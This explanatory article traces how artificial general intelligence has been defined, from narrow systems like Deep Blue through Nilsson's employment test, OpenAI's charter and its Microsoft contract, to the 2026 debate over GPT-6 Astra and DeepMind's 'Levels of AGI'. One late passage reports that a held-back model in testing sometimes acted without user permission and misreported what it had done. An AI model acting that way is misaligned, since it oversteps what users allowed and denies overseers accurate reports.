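# Artificial general intelligence defined as human-level task performance, and how a collection of narrow systems differs from one general system

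## Narrow systems, general systems and the origin of the term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability of the kind people have, as opposed to skill at one thing. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that definitions vary, but gives the common one as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Some definitions describe a kind of system, one that can learn, reason and cope with the unfamiliar, while others mainly describe results. For example, the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

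Under a task-parity definition, AI qualifies as AGI if it performs a stated set of tasks as well as people do. The definition is also economic if people do those tasks for pay. Such a definition need not require one system to do every task, so the older distinction between narrow and general systems still matters. The field also has no generally accepted test for AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares one recent model with proposals that go back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

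### One domain or many

A narrow system is competent only in the domain its makers built or trained it for. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They say the same of Watson, a later IBM system that looked far broader and beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology into insurance or call-centre support would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data. They compare this to a person needing brain surgery before each new kind of task.

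A general system is a single system that is competent in many domains and can take on tasks nobody prepared it for. An adult, for example, can fill in a tax form and then learn an unfamiliar card game. Among machines, the nearest candidates are large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, works on mathematics, writes software and operates a computer. The AGI Society collected OpenAI's figures for the model, which range from 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on the benchmark AutomationBench. Scores from different tests are not directly comparable, but one model earned them all, which no chess computer could do.

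Under a criterion that Adams and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Laird and Wray, a general system, unlike a narrow one, must be able to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Its structure may change over time, even drastically, as long as the system, not an engineer, makes the change. Adams and colleagues also wanted researchers to test the system in an open environment, so that it cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events.

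Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, is separate from how well it does any one of them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, because it does nothing else. The early language models were barely articulate, yet they were broad enough to give some sort of answer to almost any question.

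Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that AGI arrived when computers acquired language. A language model trains on a single task, as a chess engine does, but he does not consider it narrow. Predicting the next word, he says, requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered this task can respond to an open-ended range of requests. By this reasoning, the range of things a system can do after training is a better guide to its generality than the number of tasks it was trained on.

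The conclusion follows only if AGI requires breadth but no particular level of quality. Someone who requires human-level quality, or who has come to use "AGI" to mean superintelligence (as Agüera y Arcas says many people now have), can accept the same facts about the early models and still deny that they qualify. Others dispute the breadth too. Joscha Bach, a researcher who took part in the early AGI work, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first.

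### Tasks, human baselines and transfer

A task is a piece of work with a goal and some way of judging the result, such as proofreading a page or landing an aircraft. Calling the result "human-level" also requires a human baseline, which is the group of people the system is compared with. That group might be median adults, skilled workers in the trade or the best living experts. The choice matters a great deal, because a chess program of middling strength beats most adults but loses to every grandmaster.

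"Human-level" is ambiguous even after specifying which people to compare a machine with. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies forecasts about AI, considered two readings. If the phrase means at least as good as a person at everything, a qualifying machine may be far better at much of it, and will look "very super-human". If it means competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others, the standard is extremely low, because firms already pay more for certain machines than for a worker. In that sense a microscope might count as superhuman. AI Impacts used the stricter reading but warned its readers to be careful with it.

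Transfer is the use of what a system learned on one task to do better on another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, treated it as one mark of general intelligence. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a hypothetical system without transfer, a "Kludge AI" that a research team builds by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, though MIRI concedes that many people have a fairly similar profile. Test scores might not reveal the lack of transfer either, because extra hardware would let the Kludge AI improve in many domains at once. Its abilities would then correlate, much as they do in people, even though no component had learned from another.

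The Kludge AI would not necessarily have transfer, or the capacity to solve more or less arbitrary problems in arbitrary surroundings. This is a limited claim, because MIRI stipulated what its imaginary machine lacked and wrote only that such a system would "not (yet)" be general. Alfred Spector, then head of research at Google, took the opposite view. Under his "combination hypothesis", a system that combines a store of facts, language processing and neural networks, with people in the loop giving feedback, becomes intelligent as a whole.

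### An old ambition and a later name

The wish to build a machine with general ability is about forty years older than the term "artificial general intelligence". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces it to the field's founding conjecture in the 1950s, that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Adams and colleagues likewise say that human-level general intelligence was arguably the founders' goal. But the founders called their subject "artificial intelligence", without the word "general".

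A separate name became useful once the field's successes no longer signalled progress towards its original goal. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. They also cautioned, in a passage MIRI reprints, that there might be some trick that was to chess as the wheel is to the human leg, which would be very effective but so unlike the human method that it would teach little about thinking. Deep Blue bore out this caution. Nilsson (2008), in a set of lecture slides titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, listed AI tools in use in genomics, medicine and aeronautics, and remarked that little work was going towards human-level AI.

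Mark Gubrud is usually credited with the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races that he wrote at the University of Maryland. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and can take the place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

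Gubrud cared about whether the systems could replace people, whether in running a mine or factory, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He wrote that they did not have to copy the brain, be conscious or have any competence that their application did not strictly require. His reason was strategic, because people had always limited how fast a state could arm and fight. They tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. A machine that factories could copy without a twenty-year education would remove that limit. The first known definition therefore already combines two ideas that later writers separated, general knowledge inside the machine and human work that it can take over.

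Gubrud used the phrase in passing, and Ben Goertzel, who made it popular, learned of that use only later. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that this was because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. When Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions for the book, Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel used it, although he thought it lacked pizazz.

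Peter Voss, another researcher in the group, remembers a more collective decision. According to his account in the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together after finding about a dozen others working towards AI's original goal. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Voss to 2007. In both accounts, a small number of people wanted a shared name for their work. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase".

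Goertzel and Pennachin used the term "artificial general intelligence" in opposition to narrow AI, and in their book of that name they welcome any challenge to narrow AI's "overwhelming dominance". They approved of the small workshops with titles about "human-level intelligence" but preferred their own phrase, partly because the systems in their book did not necessarily try to emulate the human brain. Goertzel still holds that the human level is an arbitrary point. His favourite definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources, does not mention people, and neither do some of the mathematical measures that others have proposed. The comparison with human workers came from elsewhere.

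### Work as an early yardstick

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had also written about the chess machine, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The prediction failed. His standard was demanding, since "any work" includes manual labour as well as office work and allows no exceptions. OpenAI's standard, "most economically valuable work", is easier to meet.

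Forty years later, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. His proposal appeared in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", and Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the central passage.

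Nilsson's score is the percentage of occupations on a list that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 300 jobs on a list of 1,500, the score would be 20%. He drew his examples from America's Job Bank, which he described in his slides as listing more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes financial examiner, computer programmer and paralegal, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so software alone could not do them all. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of them.

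Nilsson then proposed, as MIRI reports, testing whether people are able to automate a job rather than whether anyone has done so. He made this adjustment partly because many current jobs will disappear for reasons unrelated to automation, as making buggy whips did. Without it, a job that disappeared because customers lost interest might count as an achievement of AI, while a working machine that nobody used would not count.

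MIRI suggested that one might run the test by fixing a list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and letting machines sit the exams. A lorry driver's licence, with its written and practical parts, would be one such exam. MIRI called this a bit "unfair", because no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself much faster.

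The exams themselves are weaker evidence. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* cautions that such tests were designed to distinguish between human candidates or judge their fitness for a task, and that the results can mislead when the candidate is a program. For example, a driving examiner has no reason to check whether a human applicant knows what a child is, though that might be the most important thing to check in a machine.

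As Nilsson knew, the fraction of jobs that machines can do is an incomplete measure, because the score is the same whether one machine does every job or each job has its own machine. To reach automation, he recommended building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose systems, in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote. In slides from three years later, he went through the skills AI researchers had programmed separately, from game playing and theorem proving to expert judgment, and asked, without answering, whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI.

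By 2012, AGI researchers including Adams, Goertzel and Bach had adopted Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on, since they judged human general intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure to be practical. Among other requirements, they also held that nobody should have to reprogram the system for a new task. OpenAI's charter, written six years later, referred to economically valuable work, a standard with decades of precedent, but left out the rule about reprogramming.

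## How the definition moved toward paid work, 2018 to 2026

Earlier descriptions of human-level AI included more than paid work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The later, informal "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers only economically valuable work, so a system could meet it without passing the coffee test or doing everything on Minsky's list.

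### From any human task to work at a computer

In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how the range of tasks in definitions of AGI shrank. The change relates to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers can carry out complex mathematical operations, but most robots still struggle to fold laundry or twist a doorknob. Mitchell says that once it became obvious that machines would keep having trouble with physical objects, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

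Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) gives a similar sequence but adds a more recent step, in which developers require AGI to do only most of the "economically valuable" tasks that a person could do at a computer, such as coding and writing accurate prose. The article dates the term AGI to the middle of the twentieth century, but the term is newer than the ambition behind it, which does date from then.

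The steps did not happen in quite that order. OpenAI wrote "economically valuable" into its charter in 2018 and did not limit the definition to work at a computer. The sequence also combines two separate restrictions. Limiting AGI to computer tasks excludes paid physical work such as making coffee in a café, while limiting it to economically valuable tasks excludes following the plot of a film for pleasure, which needs no body. The charter includes only the restriction to valuable work, but because it says "most", a system could skip a good deal of physical labour if it could do enough of everything else.

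According to Science News, some researchers still want a broader definition of AGI that includes flexible reasoning and autonomy on tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

### OpenAI's charter and its later variants

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and explains the term in passing as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019 and no change since. At first, no payment or legal right depended on whether anyone could check the definition.

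The words "highly autonomous" add a separate condition. Business Standard's *GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition into breadth across different kinds of work and enough independence to do that work without a person directing every action. A program that drafts contracts better than most lawyers would be valuable, but it would not meet the definition if a lawyer had to direct it clause by clause.

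In February 2023 OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The 2018 charter had defined it by performance at work, so a system could meet one definition but not the other. Dependable, unimaginative software that took over most paid work would meet the charter's definition, though few people would call it smarter than they are. A brilliant system that was unreliable without supervision might fit the 2023 description but fail the charter's condition on autonomy.

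Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she says that "smarter" sounds intuitive until someone tries to measure it and has to specify which humans, at what, under which conditions and with what tools. She faults the charter's wording because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. She also asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, when it gives productivity priority over care or ethical judgement. If she is right about wages, the standard could change from one decade to the next even if the machines stayed the same.

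The 2023 phrase and the older charter definition were both still in use when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave the company's definition as "generally smarter than humans". A day later, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) gave the charter's definition, so readers of the two reports were given different standards for judging the same model.

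In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, recalls that OpenAI at one point suggested defining AGI as a system that could do 80% of economically valuable human work, perhaps at the prompting of the investor Vinod Khosla. He presents this as a recollection, so it is weak evidence that the company ever adopted the figure. By 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was moving away from precision. He told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it would arrive.

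### A definition with legal consequences

The term AGI gained a legal use in July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause that Willison traces, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute such a declaration.

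The charter's definition could hardly have settled such a dispute, because the parties would have had to agree on which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and which humans a system must outperform. Willison remarks that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something "a little more concrete".

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The Information reported in December 2024, in an article that Willison quotes, that documents OpenAI had distributed to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Because this is a press account of a confidential agreement, the exact terms remain uncertain.

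Under the reported terms, the $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's early investors could claim, not an estimate of what a machine with human-level ability would earn. AGI would therefore count as achieved once OpenAI's systems were capable of generating enough profit to pay those investors in full. Because the condition referred to the ability to generate profits, someone would have had to assess that ability before the profits existed.

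Marcus called the profit criterion absurd because, by that standard, Apple's iPhones achieved AGI long ago. The reported wording covers only systems OpenAI develops, so the iPhone would not literally qualify. But his complaint that the criterion has nothing to do with cognition is fair, because a narrow system could have met it if enough customers had paid for it.

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remain the only cloud provider offering other developers access to OpenAI's models. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

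Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft also secured rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032. Microsoft would therefore have lost less from a declaration of AGI than under the original clause. The article raises the question of how a group of experts would decide that AI had reached the human level. The passages of the announcement that Willison quotes describe a procedure for making the decision but give no criterion.

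In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival had not changed, but did not say whether that definition was the charter's sentence, the reported profit figure or something else.

The arrangement lasted two more months. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue.

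The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and cited The Verge, which had reached the same conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported that reading in September when he told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

### The claims of September 2026

Earlier in 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz in an interview published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". On 3 September, at a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

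Brockman hedged the claim, although he ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also suggested that in a few years people might say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the contractual trigger no longer existed and called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

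OpenAI's written claims were more modest. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the state of the art in operating computers, software engineering, science, professional work and other fields. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. The declaration of an "AGI era" came from the company's president, speaking to journalists, and he offered part of it as a personal opinion.

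The launch materials also did not show that Astra met the charter's definition. TechRepublic noted that they omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, and relied on more specialised tests. Some of those tests resemble office work. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3%. These results show progress towards doing work without constant direction, but a score of 59.3% does not by itself establish that a system outperforms the people who do such tasks for a living.

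Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had also said that AGI was achieved back in March, which contradicts his claim that it arrived with Astra.

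Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the term shortly before the launch, within days of the company's president announcing the AGI era. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term.

Outside experts mostly objected to concluding from test results that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson did not believe that Astra had reached AGI on the public evidence, because she thought no definition or measure was stable enough to support that judgement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test of unfamiliar puzzles that Brockman had cited, called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming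 that the model was AGI.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that bears on the charter's condition of autonomy. According to a Spanish-language opinion piece in Infobae, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that in tests the model had sometimes gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had not always reported accurately what it had done.

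The piece distinguishes AI that carries out well-specified tasks under supervision from AI that an employer could leave to work unsupervised. It suggests that Brockman very probably meant the supervised kind. If so, his claim was easier to defend than one based on the charter, because the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" points towards the unsupervised kind.

### A new official word for AI

Mitchell warned in 2024 that official policies had begun to refer to AGI, and that varying definitions could change how those policies applied. In 2026 the United States government changed its terminology for "AI", but not for "AGI".

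On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers generally reserve the new term for systems far beyond human ability, but the order sets no such threshold. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that for now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. According to Infobae's summary, that law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition would plausibly include a program that recommends films.

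The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would give superintelligence a different, substantive definition. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the term would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The executive order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to consider. It did not say whether the proposal would be public. At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, covered Trump's plan to have the financial regulator make the new term compulsory but did not mention a proposed definition. So there is no public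 evidence that the adviser proposed a definition on time, though the adviser may have done so privately.

### Why paid work?

Mitchell and Science News both attribute the narrowing to the slow progress of robotics. That explains well why many definitions dropped the physical world, since a standard that included plumbing would have hidden most of the progress that language models made. It does not explain the restriction to economically valuable work, because plumbing and many of the manual jobs on Nilsson's 2005 list are economically valuable. If OpenAI had designed its charter's definition to avoid robotics, the definition would have mentioned cognitive or computer-based tasks, which it does not.

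Another explanation is that investors and parties to contracts needed something they could count. This is much more convincing for the reported $100 billion criterion than for the charter, which OpenAI published fifteen months before Microsoft's first investment. The parties to the $100 billion criterion needed a condition they could apply, and they reportedly took it from what the investors were entitled to receive.

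The contract may also have restrained what OpenAI's executives said. While the clause was in force, a public declaration of AGI could have started a dispute with the company's largest partner. Brockman made his declaration about four months after the amendment, and when a reporter asked whether it was formal, he brought up the end of the contractual trigger himself. But OpenAI had also just released a considerably stronger model, which could also explain the timing, and one episode is not enough to tell which mattered more.

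Many critics attribute the shift to marketing. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Siegler made the same charge after Brockman's briefing and argued that OpenAI now saw no downside in using the term to its advantage. The charge is hard to dismiss because Altman himself has described AGI as a marketing term.

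Marketing, however, explains loose use of the term "AGI" better than it explains the charter's definition. A phrase like "the AGI era" is useful in advertising because it sounds momentous and commits the company to nothing. A promise to outperform people at most economically valuable work is riskier, since outsiders can compare it with what happens in workplaces. The definition may still have had some commercial appeal, because it describes AI that does paid work, which companies hope to sell.

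Some researchers wanted criteria they could observe. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The levels depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Morris told Scientific American that how language models produce their results is an important scientific question, but that she and her co-authors wanted to acknowledge "the practicality of what's happening". She thought people appreciated the proposal because it was practical and empirical.

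Nilsson also wanted observable criteria when he proposed his employment test, before OpenAI existed and with no contract to satisfy. That precedent makes the same wish the most plausible explanation of the charter's wording, though this is an inference from the dates and the resemblance, not from anything the drafters said.

Observable criteria still have to be fully specified. Scientific American points out that the DeepMind proposal did not specify which tasks to test, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human level of skill. Morris called the choice of tasks an active area of research. OpenAI's charter has the same gaps, and Microsoft and OpenAI had to fill them, at least for their own purposes, once money depended on what counted as AGI.

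### Who moved the goalposts?

In a post from around the start of 2025, Marcus wrote that he believes the definition was reasonably clear all along and that companies have kept changing it. The date can be inferred from the post's reference to "a lot more of that in 2025" and its discussion of the profit criterion that The Information had reported in December 2024. In May 2023, after conversations with Goertzel and Legg, he had defined AGI as a flexible and general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Marcus says Goertzel and Legg approved his wording, and Voss was content with it too.

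He lists four ways in which others departed from it:

- **Work.** The charter replaced cognitive criteria with economically valuable work. Marcus calls this a retreat, because separate specialised systems could in principle take over every job, one at a time, without any of them being general.
- **Profit.** The reported agreement with Microsoft dropped any reference to cognition.
- **Declaring victory.** In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, and so, Marcus says, fitted the definition to whatever current systems happened to do.
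- **No definition.** Other writers, Altman among them, discuss the consequences of AGI at length without committing themselves to what it is.

The chronology weakens part of Marcus's argument. He presents OpenAI's 2023 phrase, "generally smarter than humans", as close to the accepted meaning and says there has been "mission creep" ever since, but the charter's economic definition is five years older than that phrase. OpenAI started with the economic definition, added the cognitive phrase, and went on using both. The idea of measuring AI by work also predates 2018, as Gubrud's paper and Nilsson's test show. Marcus's argument is stronger on the profit criterion, because neither Nilsson nor the charter's drafters had proposed measuring profit.

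Sceptics face the opposite accusation, that they raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed in 2004 that once AI researchers solve a problem, others stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss such abilities as merely mechanical to preserve what is distinctive about humanity.

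In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter* (Scientific American, November 2025), Deni Ellis Béchard writes that chess was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won in 1997, after which it mattered less. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news. A friend of Béchard's argued that most people in 1995 would have judged today's systems humanlike, or perhaps superhuman.

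People do tend to think less of a test once a machine passes it, but sometimes they have good reason. Those who discounted Deep Blue's victory could point to the caution about chess that Newell, Shaw and Simon had written nearly forty years earlier. A machine's success can itself be evidence that a test measured less than people had assumed, as Deep Blue's was for chess.

Béchard goes further and suggests that the concept of AGI itself emerged from this habit of raising the bar. Mitchell instead thinks researchers adopted the term around the turn of the century because they wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines, which they thought their colleagues had lost sight of. Her account fits better with what Goertzel and Voss remember. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, regarded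 "AGI" as a pejorative because it implied that everyone working on narrower problems was wasting their time, although many of those problems later helped the whole field advance.

Both accusations are easier to judge when someone has written down the standard before the result is known. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis did this for a bet that Marcus offered to Elon Musk. Their tests included watching a film and explaining the characters' motives, doing the same with a novel, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. One of the hardest was converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. Anyone can check whether Marcus later asks for more. This is harder to check against his general definition, because it does not say how reliable a system must be, or at which tasks, to be comparable with a human.

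## The parts of a task-parity definition

Marcus and Davis could list each test because their bet covered only a few tasks, but OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" covers an entire economy. To check whether a system meets such a definition, someone would first have to decide which tasks count, how to weight them, which people to compare the system with, how much of the work it has to pass, how to combine the results, and whether it must also be affordable or work without supervision. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the same system qualifies.

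### The parity share

Most of these decisions appear in one short formula:

P = Σ wᵢ · 1[sᵢ ≥ hᵢ]

P is the parity share, the fraction of all the work, measured by value, that a system does at least as well as people do. Each task has a number, i. The weight wᵢ is that task's share of total value, for example its share of all wages, so the weights add up to 1. The system's score on the task is sᵢ, and hᵢ is the score that the human baseline achieves on it. The term 1[sᵢ ≥ hᵢ] equals 1 if the system reaches the baseline and 0 if it falls short, and Σ means adding up the results over all tasks. The system meets the definition if P is above a stated pass mark. (OpenAI's word "outperform" strictly requires sᵢ to be higher than hᵢ, so that a tie would not count.)

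Suppose an economy has only four kinds of work, with these invented figures:

| Kind of work | Share of wages | System's score (median worker = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and analysis | 30% | 1.5 |
| Software | 25% | 1.2 |
| Managing people and projects | 20% | 0.6 |
| Physical work | 25% | 0.1 |

Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether this system is AGI if they use different definitions. The system reaches the median worker's level in documents and software, so P is 0.30 + 0.25, or 55%, and it passes a definition that requires "most work". If the definition leaves out physical work, the other three kinds have a total weight of 0.75, and P rises to 0.55 ÷ 0.75, or about 73%. If the definition requires all tasks, the system fails whether or not physical work counts. If the standard is an expert 1.3 times as good as the median worker, the system still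 beats the expert at documents but not at software, and P over all four kinds of work falls to 30%.

The formula does not measure how far a score is from the baseline. If the system's management score rose from 0.6 to 0.95, P would stay at 55%, even though the improvement would matter to an employer. Like Nilsson's percentage of jobs, the formula also does not record whether one machine or several produced the scores. An ensemble, meaning a collection of specialised systems whose combined output counts as one result, can therefore meet a definition of this form unless the definition requires a single system to perform the tasks.

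### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) makes several of these choices explicitly. It compares nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and draws six principles from them.

"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition should focus on what a system can do and cover performance as well as generality, since a model that attempts everything but is often wrong does not yet qualify. The definition should include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it should not require physical ability. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, because legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, including things with social or artistic value. The definition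 should also mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint, much as the car industry grades self-driving vehicles.

The result is a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. Its example systems date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues describe the systems' placement as approximate.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
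|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | The grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
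| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A rating gives the minimum level that a system reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

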